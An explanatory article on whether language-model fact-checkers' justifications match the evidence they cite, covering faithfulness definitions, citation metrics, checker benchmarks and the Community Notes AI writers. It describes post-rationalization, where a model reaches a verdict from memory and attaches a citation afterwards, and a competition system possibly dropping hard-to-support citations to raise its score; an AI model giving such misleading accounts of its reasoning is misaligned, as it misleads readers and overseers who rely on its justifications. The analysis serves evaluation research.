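# Do language models' fact-checking justifications match the evidence they cite?

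## What a verdict's justification is and what faithfulness means

Automated fact-checking uses software to assess whether claims are true. The software, called a verifier, takes a claim, gathers relevant text, and gives a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information. Most recent verifiers run on large language models and also write a justification, a short text that explains the verdict and usually cites the evidence. A professional fact-checker can spend hours or days on a single claim. Someone who uses a verifier to save that time will probably read the justification without repeating the search, so the justification needs to be trustworthy.

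A justification may misreport the passages it cites, which a reader can catch by opening the source. It may also describe the passages correctly even though the model reached its verdict some other way, for example from information stored during training, and the reader can't detect that by checking the source.

### From a claim to a cited justification

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. Verification consists of predicting a verdict and producing a justification. For example, a system might have to verify the hoax claim that Facebook will donate one dollar for every share of a photograph of a sick boy.

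The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact debunked the post in December 2019. Its article later became part of PolitiHop, a dataset of 500 claims that Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, built from PolitiFact articles. Annotators marked the sentences in each article that suffice to settle the claim. For this claim, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, show three numbered passages, which in paraphrase run as follows:

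- Passage 9: Facebook does not base donations on how many shares or comments a post gets.
- Passage 10: the post belongs to a long-running scam that attracts attention with a false promise of money for a sick child.
- Passage 11: in 2015 the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, put out a statement about such scams.

A live verifier would have to find these passages by searching the web or a document collection. PolitiHop supplies the article, so a person or a language model only has to choose the relevant sentences from an average of 28. The verdict comes next. PolitiHop's labels are true, half-true and false, and this claim is false. A later PolitiFact article on a similar hoax, O'Rourke's *No, this girl doesn’t get a dollar for a kidney transplant*, gives the original rating as "Pants on Fire". A verifier would label the claim "refuted". Guo and colleagues prefer "supported"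 and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess whether the evidence itself is right. Finally, a language model writes a paragraph that cites the chosen passages by number.

In the system of Xing and colleagues, the language model that writes the justification receives the verdict as part of its input. They intended a separate classifier to issue the verdicts and the language model to make them interpretable. In that setup, the language model has no access to the classifier's reasons, so it can describe a cited passage accurately and still only guess why the classifier answered "refuted". A verifier that produces the verdict and justification in a single run can, at least in principle, report its own reasons.

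Such systems already write for the public. On the social network X, volunteers in the Community Notes programme attach short, sourced notes to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm shows a note widely once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X has also allowed AI systems to write notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) develop the largest of these AI writers, the Community Writer, and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A classifier picks posts likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of the language model Grok then research each post on the web and on X. Each version may draft a note or decline, for instance because it finds no adequate source. Other models filter the drafts before human raters see them. A note carries no formal label, but publishing one amounts to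 a verdict that the post is misleading.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52 percent of the notes that X displayed widely. Growth had been fast. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, counted 31,464 notes from all AI writers together between September 2025 and March 2026, or 13.9 percent of the notes displayed in that period. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a smaller writer of their own on X for three months and published 1,614 notes. Raters near the political centre scored these notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1.

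X's quality checks examine only the finished note and its links. Before a new AI writer can publish, at least 95 percent of its 50 most recent notes must contain working links. The Community Writer also compares posts that contain pictures or video with screenshots of the sources, which tests whether the source backs the note. Raters then judge whether the note is helpful, and they can tag it for poor sourcing. A note that Grok wrote from memory, with a suitable link found afterwards, could pass all of these checks.

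### Four properties of a justification

A justification can be judged separately from whether the verdict is correct. It has *evidence support* if the cited passages contain what it attributes to them. Researchers often treat this as entailment, where one text, if true, makes another true. The justification has *process faithfulness* if it reports what actually led the model to its verdict, including the evidence the model used. Its *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a reader.

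The four justifications below, written for illustration, all reach the correct verdict on the Facebook claim.

| Justification | How the verifier reached its verdict | Evidence support | Process faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuted. Facebook does not donate money according to how often users share a photograph (passage 9)." | It relied on passage 9. | Yes | Yes |
| "Refuted. Facebook does not donate money according to how often users share a photograph (passage 9)." | It relied on similar hoaxes in its training data and attached passage 9 afterwards. | Yes | No |
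| "Refuted. Facebook announced in 2015 that it had stopped paying for shares (passage 11)." | It relied on passage 11, which it misinterpreted. | No | Yes |
| "Refuted. Facebook's rules allow donations to hospitals only, never to single patients." | It relied on its training data and made up the rule. | No | No |

The sentence about a 2015 announcement accurately describes a bad inference. The model mistook a statement by the Better Business Bureau for one by Facebook, and that mistake produced the verdict. A developer repairing the verifier needs a justification to reveal such mistakes, but the sentence gives a reader false information about Facebook. Guo and colleagues similarly say that a good justification should reflect the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is correct, which means a wrong verdict can have a faithful justification.

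*Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 199 papers, uses the term *verification hallucination* for cases like the made-up rule about hospitals, where the model gives the right label but supports it with faulty reasoning or invented evidence. The definition also covers the 2015 announcement, but the survey distinguishes misinterpreting evidence given to the model (intrinsic hallucination) from fabricating facts or references (extrinsic hallucination). Scoring a verifier only by its labels will miss both. The survey cites an estimate that roughly 80 percent of explanations contain hallucinated details when a model writes them without worked examples in the prompt.

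Evidence support is also easy to misjudge by eye, and the Facebook example in Xing and colleagues' paper may contain a failure. The last sentence of their generated explanation cites passage 11 for the idea that an apparently benign post helps scammers spread further deceptions. Passage 11, as printed, is about the Better Business Bureau. The explanation's wording looks much more like a paraphrase of the sentence just before passage 11 in PolitiFact's article, which is about how a seemingly harmless tactic wins scammers followers. Either the model cited the wrong passage or the printed example misnumbers the passages. Most readers would miss either error because the sentence is plausible and has a citation.

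Ratings of how plausible an explanation is don't reliably track how well the evidence supports it. Xing and colleagues asked annotators to rate from 0 to 100 how helpful each explanation was, in two settings. When people had chosen the evidence, GPT-3.5's explanations averaged about 72 and GPT-4's about 67, although GPT-3.5 cited less accurately (0.52 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect). This result is only suggestive, because individual ratings varied by some 20 points around those averages, and GPT-4 scored higher on both measures when the models chose their own evidence.

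### One word for two properties

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They argue that this may be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

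Jacovi and Goldberg's advice on measuring faithfulness is stricter than common practice. They argue that people should not rate it, because people cannot see the model's reasoning and would not need the explanation if they could. Human-written reference answers are no better as a standard, because they reflect what the model *should* have done. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

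Much of the fact-checking literature uses "faithfulness" to mean something else. Xing and colleagues call an explanation "faithful to the source evidence" when its citations are accurate, which is evidence support. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that work on question answering also often uses "answer faithfulness" to mean the correctness of citations. Vykopal and colleagues use the word in both senses within one survey, but recommend that evaluations score the verdict, the use of evidence and the faithfulness of the reasoning separately.

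So a verifier with "95 percent faithful explanations" might rarely misquote its evidence, or its explanations might have passed some test of what drives its verdicts. A buyer can't tell which from the number alone. From here on, *evidence support* means that an explanation matches the passage it cites, and *process faithfulness* means that it matches how the model actually reached its verdict. "Faithful" on its own refers to process faithfulness.

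### When a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues give a definition for single citations that combines the two properties. Let *A* be the set of documents that the model retrieved as context, *s* a statement in its output, and *a* the document cited for *s*. The citation is faithful if

1. *a* belongs to *A*,
2. *a* supports *s*, and
3. *a* causally affected *s*.

By this standard, the 2015 announcement fails on support, even though passage 11 did influence it. The version of the donations sentence that came from training data fails on causation. Wallat and colleagues call this second failure *post-rationalization*, where the model first produces an answer from parametric knowledge (what its weights retain from training) and then looks for a document that agrees.

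Their definition comes from question answering, where the cited statement usually is the answer. But a fact-checking justification contains both a verdict and sentences about the passages, and a passage can cause one without causing the other. Suppose a model decides on "refuted" from memory and then paraphrases passage 9. The passage caused the sentence, so the citation meets all three conditions, but the justification as a whole misrepresents why the model rejected the claim. Process faithfulness therefore also requires the evidence to have caused the verdict.

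A reader can check the first two conditions without running the model. To check membership in *A*, the reader looks at the list of passages the verifier received. To check support, the reader compares the statement with the passage, which can be laborious or open to dispute. But causation depends on what the model would have written if the passage had been missing or different, and a finished justification shows only what it did write. Two justifications in the table of examples are identical, but only one is faithful. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital and cites a document for "Berlin". Its output is the same whether it took the answer from the document or from its training.

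An experimenter can reveal the difference by intervening, which means changing something and running the model again. In one such method, erasure, Jacovi and Goldberg describe deleting the parts of the input that an explanation presents as important and checking whether the prediction changes. Wallat and colleagues derive two further expectations from their definition. Altering the relevant information in a cited document should change either the statement or how the model arrives at it. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Their experiment, which plants words from the answer in other documents, builds on this second expectation.

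An intervention can also target the written reasoning. One test in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of fact verification, forces a wrong verdict on the model and examines the justification that results. Another masks words in the justification that give away the verdict, such as "refuted".

None of these interventions is conclusive for a single claim. Passages 9 and 10 each refute the Facebook hoax, so a verifier that used passage 9 might still give the same verdict if that passage were removed. Jacovi and Goldberg expected any explanation method to fail on some inputs, so they called for grading how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input instead of labeling it faithful or unfaithful.

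| Test | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each statement with its cited passage | The justification, the passages, and a person or model to compare them | Evidence support |
| Score the justification against one by a human | A reference justification for the same claim | Similarity to the reference, an indirect sign of evidence support at best |
| Test the judges | Justifications with known faults | How far to trust a human reader or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) |
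| Remove the cited evidence | A verifier that one can run again on altered evidence | Process faithfulness: whether the verdict depends on the evidence |
| Plant words from the answer in another passage | A verifier that one can run again on altered evidence | Process faithfulness: whether the model added the citation after the answer |
| Alter the written reasoning or force a verdict | Control over the text that the model generates | Process faithfulness: whether the reasoning produced the verdict |

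## Checking each statement against the passage it cites

Comparing a justification with its passages is the cheapest of these tests, because nobody has to run the verifier again. A person or a model works through the finished text in five steps:

1. Split the text into single statements.
2. Reword each statement so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Pair it with the passage or passages it cites.
4. Decide whether those passages support it.
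5. Combine the decisions into a score.

Here is a justification for the verdict on the Facebook hoax, again written for illustration:

> The claim is false. Facebook does not base donations on how many shares a post gets (passage 9). The post is part of a long-running scam that falsely promises money for a sick child (passages 10 and 11). The Better Business Bureau put out a statement about such scams in 2015 (passage 11). That year, Facebook stopped paying for shares (passage 11).

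### Splitting, rewording and pairing

Each sentence in this example makes one assertion, but real justifications often make several in a single sentence. A checker that judges such a sentence as a whole may approve it because most of it is right. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore first uses a language model to break each text into short, self-contained factual statements.

Some evidence suggests that splitting helps. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker sold by their company. It gives each part of a text to several models separately. The checker correctly judged 15 summaries of news articles that one of those models misjudged when reading each summary whole. Eight of these judgments depended on a single wrong detail that was found only by checking sentence by sentence. But the checker could also be too strict. It accepted 71 percent of the supported statements in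 a set from Wikipedia, while the same model on its own accepted 88 percent.

A sentence may need rewording before anyone can check it separately, because its meaning can depend on the sentences around it. For example, "That year, Facebook stopped paying for shares" has to become "In 2015, Facebook stopped paying for shares". Test sets for checkers often include statements that still need this rewording. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected examples from 14 test sets and found statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" refers to. They had a language model assess each statement without its document, and discarded the roughly 42 percent of examples whose statements it labelled ambiguous or unverifiable.

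A program normally pairs each statement with the passage it cites by looking for citation markers in a fixed format. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, found that one language model broke the required format in 5 of 20 articles. Those articles got zero for their citations, regardless of their content.

### Citation recall and citation precision

CheckThat! is a recurring competition for fact-checking systems. Its 2026 edition, which *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes, was the first in which teams had to generate complete fact-checking articles. Each system receives a claim, the verdict and the source documents. Two of the competition's four scores concern citations, and Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, define them for each sentence that carries a citation:

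- *Citation recall* is 1 if the cited passages, taken together, entail the sentence. Otherwise it is 0.
- *Citation precision* is 1 if recall is 1 and every cited passage is necessary, meaning that the entailment fails when any one of them is removed. Otherwise it is 0.

The score for a whole text is the average over its cited sentences. The example above works out as follows.

| Statement | Passages cited | Recall | Precision | Reason |
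|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is false. | None | – | – | It has no citation, so it doesn't count. |
| Facebook does not base donations on shares. | 9 | 1 | 1 | Passage 9 says so. |
| The post belongs to a long-running scam. | 10, 11 | 1 | 0 | Passage 10 is enough without passage 11. |
| The Better Business Bureau put out a statement about such scams in 2015. | 11 | 1 | 1 | Passage 11 says so. |
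| In 2015, Facebook stopped paying for shares. | 11 | 0 | 0 | Passage 11 says nothing of the kind. |
| **Average** | | **3/4 = 0.75** | **2/4 = 0.50** | |

Other researchers use these terms differently. In *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), which evaluates long answers about cryptocurrencies, citation precision is the share of cited statements that the source supports, directly or by derivation. Under that definition, precision in this example would be 0.75, the same as recall under CheckThat!'s definition. If the uncited sentence counted as a failure, recall would be 3/5, or 0.60. Anyone comparing two systems' citation scores needs to know which formula was used for each.

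CheckThat!'s precision also penalises corroboration, which fact-checkers value. If a justification cites two independent sources that each establish a statement, neither source is necessary, so precision is 0. Low precision can therefore mean that a justification cites irrelevant passages or that it corroborates its statements. Recall is the better guide to whether a justification misreports its evidence.

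### Deciding whether a passage supports a statement

Human annotators usually use the Attributable to Identified Sources standard, which Rashkin and colleagues developed. As Xing and colleagues describe it, an annotator asks whether "according to [the passage], [the statement]" holds. The standard applies to a statement's *explicature*, its meaning in context with pronouns and other references filled in. Writing explicatures takes a lot of work, so most automatic methods skip them.

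A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates the probability that a passage entails a statement. Hasan and colleagues' system accepts the passage as support when that probability exceeds 0.5. NLI models are small and fast, but they are usually given the statement without the rest of the justification. Xing and colleagues gave people, two NLI models and several large language models the same annotation task, and the language models' labels matched people's much more closely. They attribute this to the language models having the whole justification as context. Part of the NLI models' disadvantage therefore comes from skipping the rewording step.

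Researchers have also trained small language models specifically to predict whether a document supports a statement. One of these, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, was trained on 14,000 existing NLI examples and 21,000 synthetic ones. Seo and colleagues compared it with 12 general language models, using F1 scores averaged over the two labels. MiniCheck scored 81.2 out of 100, while OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, scored 88.7. Their scores were close on ordinary documents (82.0 against 85.4). They were further apart on Hover, which requires connecting facts from several documents (74.9 against 85.3), and on CoverBench, which includes tables and structured data (59.3 against 75.1). Seo and colleagues narrowed this gap by adding synthetic training examples that combine several documents, which raised the scores of a model of similar size from 58.5 to 66.0 on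 CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover.

A general language model can do this check with only a prompt, and the prompt determines how strict the check is. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) allows the label "supported" only when the cited passages establish the whole claim, and it requires an exact quotation from each passage. The label is "refuted" if a passage contradicts any important part of the claim.

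In 2026 several companies released decision models, a cheaper alternative that answers a closed question with a probability and writes no text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one of these, Jev, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand statements and GPT-6 Astra about 9 dollars.

### How accurate the checkers are

Most recent comparisons use LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a statement. Its test split has 29,320 statements. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the benchmark measures support from the evidence documents, so a true statement that the document doesn't back up counts as unsupported.

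The benchmark's score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported statements that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported statements that it catches. Guessing gives 50. The leaderboard averages this score across 11 datasets. In mid-November 2026 the best published average was 79.45, from a decision model called nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson's system effectively tied it at 79.51.

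That headline number hides large differences. Hobbs and Hinson also ran the three unnamed models in their system separately on a sample of 2,992 statements.

| Checker | Supported statements accepted | Unsupported statements caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |
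| GauntletScore, which combines all three | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |

Suppose a justification contains ten statements and one of them is unsupported. At these rates, decision model A would miss the unsupported statement about a third of the time and wrongly flag about one of the nine supported ones. The frontier model would miss it only a fifth of the time but wrongly flag almost two supported ones. Someone who publishes justifications automatically should probably prefer the frontier model, while an editor with little time might prefer model A.

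On 495 statements, do Rosario and Atef found a similar split. Jev and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same balanced accuracy (73.3 and 73.8), but Jev approved 23 percent of the unsupported statements, while GPT-6 Astra approved 14 percent. They instructed GPT-6 Astra not to write out any reasoning, and at the low effort setting it mostly did no internal reasoning either. The high setting added only 0.3 points. They did not try a prompt that invites reasoning, so the model may be able to do better.

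Statements are harder to check against long documents. Decision model A scored 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on those of 800 words or more. This matters for fact-checking because a verifier that searches the web will often cite an entire article.

The checkers do worst when a passage is on the right topic but doesn't support the statement. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted real legal citations in controlled ways and asked 14 model configurations whether each citation supported its sentence. When the cited case was replaced with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93 to 100 percent of the time. When only the page number within the same case was changed, they detected 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in legal briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it discussed the same subject. GPT-5.4 with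 extended reasoning missed 40 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions. Instructing the models to check the specific page cited helped them detect these errors, but it also made them reject more valid citations.

Verma's labels are imperfect because a neighbouring page can also support the same sentence. Three legal analysts agreed with the labels in 84 to 88 percent of the cases they reviewed, so label errors could explain only part of the misses. A fact-checking model that cites passage 11 for the content of passage 10 makes much the same mistake as someone who cites the wrong page.

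Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, asked separately whether each cited source was relevant to the statement and whether it supported it. In one of their examples, a statement that a Taylor series is a *finite* sum of terms cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but contradicts the statement, because it defines the series as an infinite sum. They tested eight language models on 624 pairs of statements and citations, many of which contained deliberate errors. The best model's F1 for relevance was 0.91. For support, the eight models' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The support question was hard by design, because only 18 percent of the citations supported their statement.

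### What the standard test sets test

A checker with 80 percent balanced accuracy might be good at finding matching words or good at reasoning about evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, investigated which of these LLM-AggreFact rewards. They had GPT-4o-mini reason step by step through the 30,400 examples in the benchmark's development split and kept the 24,100 cases where its answer matched the human label. They then reviewed 1,000 of these by hand and sorted the reasoning into six types:

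- finding a span of text that directly supports or contradicts the statement
- interpreting something that the document implies
- noticing that the document lacks the information
- combining information from several places
- noticing that the statement is broader or narrower than the document
- checking a sequence of steps

Direct matching was by far the most common type of check. Checking a sequence of steps was very rare, at about 0.9 percent of examples even in the dataset where it appeared most. The datasets also differed a lot. About half of the examples in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, required combining information, while more than 70 percent of those in FactCheck-GPT required noticing that something was missing.

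These proportions probably overstate how easy the benchmark is. Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the examples that GPT-4o-mini got "wrong", a fifth of the total, and these are likely to include the ones that require difficult reasoning. In their main example, MiniCheck was given a document that puts the boiling point of water at 212°F, and it rejected the statement that water boils at 100°C. A much smaller model, which they had trained to reason before answering, correctly accepted the statement. But its written reasoning falsely equated 100°C with 100°F, then equated it with 212°F two sentences later.

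They trained that small model partly to see where checkers fail, and its errors varied by field. On general text, it most often erred by accepting statements because they shared words with the document. On scientific claims, it was too cautious and rejected statements unless the document spelled out every component. On mathematical claims, most of its errors were in arithmetic. A checker that performs well on news may therefore do badly on claims about statistics, which fact-checkers constantly encounter.

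Some of the labels are also unreliable. Seo and colleagues reviewed a balanced sample of 1,749 examples from the 14 test sets and found that 6.7 percent had the wrong label and 9.1 percent were ambiguous. After they fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, o1's score without worked examples rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine models they ranked.

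Some of the affected datasets matter a lot in current comparisons. After the review, the number of unsupported statements fell from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample. All the leading systems still score around 60 on ExpertQA. Much of GauntletScore's lead over its own components comes from AggreFact-CNN, whose test split has only 57 unsupported statements.

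So scores on LLM-AggreFact level off near 80 partly because of errors in the labels, and today's best checkers are probably more accurate than that on clear cases. But Seo and colleagues' correction is also biased, because they reviewed only examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label and three automatic judges approved of that model's reasoning. Mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators went uncorrected. Verma's wrong page numbers are still better evidence that near misses are hard to catch, because those errors are known in advance.

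### Hiding a citation and asking where it belongs

Xing and colleagues designed a test, called citation masking and recovery, that leaves each sentence in its context so that nobody has to reword it. The experimenter picks one evidence passage and deletes its citation marker from the justification. An annotator then sees the claim, the verdict, the passages and the altered justification, and either marks every sentence that should cite the chosen passage or answers that none should.

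Let *C* be the set of sentences that originally cited the passage and *A* the set that the annotator marks. Then

- precision = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|
- recall = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision, recall and F1 here measure agreement between the writer of the justification and the annotator, unlike the citation precision and recall above. Suppose the experimenter hides passage 9 in the Facebook example. The annotator correctly marks the sentence about donations, but also marks "The claim is false", since passage 9 supports that too. Precision is then 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

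The experiment used 100 claims from PolitiHop. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 each wrote some justifications from passages that people had selected and others from passages the model had selected itself. For each claim, five annotators from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk checked one randomly chosen passage. The annotators came from a pool of 68 who had passed control questions.

The human annotators scored GPT-4 highest, with an average F1 of 0.74 on evidence it had selected itself and 0.63 on human-selected evidence. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 scored about 0.5 on both kinds of evidence. Individual results varied widely, and GPT-4's average of 0.74 had a standard deviation of 0.31.

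Xing and colleagues then had language models do the annotating, which made it affordable to hide every passage in turn. They called a citation "fully attributed" if its F1 was at least 0.6, and counted the justifications in which every citation passed. With GPT-4 as the annotator, 31 percent of GPT-4's justifications passed with human-selected evidence and 9 percent with machine-selected evidence. These percentages varied greatly with the choice of annotator.

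| Annotator | Fully attributed, human-selected evidence | Fully attributed, machine-selected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 35% |
| LLaMA 2 | 45% | 24% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 34% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 9% |
| Gemma | 24% | 5% |
| Mistral | 19% | 8% |

Of these, GPT-4 agreed best with the human annotators, so 31 percent is the most credible figure. But the other 69 percent of the justifications do not necessarily misreport their evidence. GPT-4's recall as an annotator was 0.96 on these texts, so it nearly always found the sentence that had carried the citation. Its precision was only 0.56 because it also marked other sentences. One extra sentence lowers F1 to 0.67, which passes, and two lower it to 0.5, which fails. Many of the failures are therefore probably cases where several sentences could reasonably have cited the same passage.

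Most of the fall from 31 to 9 percent could also come from the number of citations alone. GPT-4 selected about 5.1 passages per claim, while people had selected about 3.2, and a justification with more citations has more chances to fail. If 31 percent of justifications pass with 3.2 citations, and citations fail independently, each citation passes about 69 percent of the time. At that rate, about 15 percent of justifications would pass with 5.1 citations. The average F1 per passage, which isn't lowered just by adding citations, fell only from 0.67 to 0.60. The human annotators scored the machine-selected evidence higher, but they saw just one passage per claim. Xing and colleagues conclude that human-selected evidence leads to better attribution. That may well be right, but the effect is smaller than the fall from 31 to 9 percent suggests.

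The test can also miss misrepresentation. An annotator looking for the sentence that matches a 2015 statement by the Better Business Bureau might well pick "In 2015, Facebook stopped paying for shares" because of the date. The citation would then get a perfect score although the sentence is false. Masking and recovery is good at detecting citations attached to the wrong sentence, but somebody has to compare a sentence with its passage directly to find out whether it distorts the passage.

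### How well newer systems cite

The models that wrote these justifications date from 2023, and newer ones are much better at supplying citations and exact quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured what share of models' clinical statements had a citation and what share had a word-for-word quotation from the source. Under the strictest rule for matching citations to statements, GPT-4.1 mini had a citation for 48 percent of its statements and an exact quotation for 34 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 99.8 and 98.3 percent, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.9 percent on both, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 100 percent. A reader can search for an exact quotation in seconds, but still has to judge whether it supports the statement.

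It is less clear that cited sources now support models' statements better. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which the cited sources did not fully support 50 to 90 percent of the responses from seven language models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. More recent models still add claims that are not in the document they are summarising. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard by the company Vectara, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Support also seems to get worse in long searches. Leung and colleagues report an earlier finding by Onweller and colleagues that the accuracy of citation support in research agents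 falls by about 42 percent as tool calls increase from 2 to 150.

The newest figures for fact-checking texts come from CheckThat! 2026, where systems wrote articles about 1,158 claims. Galat and Rizoiu, who placed second of 11 teams, report a citation recall of 0.67 for the winner, 0.30 for their own system and 0.24 for the organisers' baseline.

The competition's scoring rejected 70 percent of the second-placed team's cited sentences, but most of these rejections are probably errors by the model that checked them or errors in reading the citation format. The team's system used a template that copied each cited sentence from the source and put "According to" and the name of the website in front. A sound checker would accept nearly all of these sentences, but the competition used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, a very small language model. Galat and Rizoiu gained points by using the same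 model to predict which copied sentences it would accept. We can therefore learn little from CheckThat!'s citation scores about how often the articles misreport their sources.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Even a checker that correctly judges every statement against its cited passage would approve some justifications that leave out important evidence. If a verifier is assessing a claim that a supplement shortens colds, it might retrieve two small trials in favour and one large trial against. A justification that accurately describes the two small trials and omits the large one would have perfect citation recall and precision. To catch the omission, a checker needs a list of the facts that the justification *should* mention. *Beyond Precision* compiles such lists for general questions and calculates what share of the facts a text covers, which it calls factual recall. For a disputed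 claim, somebody has to decide which facts belong on the list, which is much of a fact-checker's job.

CheckThat! has a simpler measure, the share of the supplied sources that an article cites at least once. Galat and Rizoiu's template cited 99.6 percent of them without constructing any argument, while the winning system cited only 56 percent. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winning system dropped citations that the checker would have rejected, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, the competition rewards leaving out sources that are hard to summarise, which may include contrary evidence.

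This check also misses sentences without citations. In many justifications, as in the Facebook example, the verdict itself has no citation. CryptoAnalystBench has separate labels for statements that lack a necessary citation and statements that need none. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a system can improve its score by removing the citations from its weakest sentences.

Inferences from several passages are hard to check for two reasons. A checker that compares a statement with one passage at a time will reject a conclusion that follows only from several passages together, which is why citation recall pools the passages. Splitting a sentence into separate statements can also remove the inference. "The photograph dates from 2012, so it can't show last week's flood" becomes one statement about the date and another about the flood, and neither includes the "so" that connects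 them. Hasan and colleagues' system had a higher citation recall than the baseline (0.34 against 0.24), but its articles agreed less with the human-written ones (0.245 against 0.298). They think the system supported individual sentences without reproducing the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the verdict. The third-placed team similarly reports in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) that repairing citations improved the citation scores but barely changed the agreement with the human-written articles.

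Finally, this kind of check can't detect a verdict reached from memory, and optimising for a high score may encourage post-rationalization. When Hasan and colleagues' system finds a factual sentence without a citation, it searches the evidence for a passage that entails the sentence and attaches that passage. This raises citation recall and may help readers, but the sentence was already written, and the system doesn't test whether the passage influenced it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites van Dort and Heuss (2026), who traced the process inside a model and found that its decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

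## Scoring a justification against one written by a human

If a fact-checker has already written about a claim, their text shows which facts a justification should mention. Researchers call such a text a reference justification and score generated justifications by how closely they match it. This scoring doesn't use the cited passages, but it can reveal omissions that a citation check misses, such as the large trial left out of the supplement example.

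### Where the references come from

Many references are passages from professional fact-checkers' articles. PolitiFact, for example, closes its articles with a section called "Our ruling", which sums up the reasons for the verdict. The 2018 dataset LIAR-PLUS used passages like these as justifications. Zeng and Gao (2024) did the same in *JustiLM* for their dataset ExClaim. It has 6,951 claims, 987 of them reserved for testing. They searched each article for phrases such as "Our ruling" or "Our rating", extracted the passage that followed, and dropped any claim whose article had no such passage. The passages average about 130 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

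PUBHEALTH contains about 12,200 health claims with explanations by journalists. In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) had annotators examine 52 of these explanations, half of which contained information that was in neither the claim nor the accompanying text. Zarharan and colleagues suggest that journalists draw on several sources and sometimes on their own knowledge. Another possible reason is that the annotators worked from the GPT-3.5 article summaries given to the models in this study, in which case they would have counted anything missing from a summary as extra information.

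*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, instead uses reference justifications written by paid annotators. One annotator reads the fact-checking article and rebuilds its reasoning as questions and answers, backed by web pages from before the date of the claim. Another annotator, who doesn't see the article, gives a verdict based only on the questions and answers and writes a justification for it. If the two annotators' verdicts differ, new annotators repeat both steps. If the verdicts differ again, the claim is dropped from the dataset.

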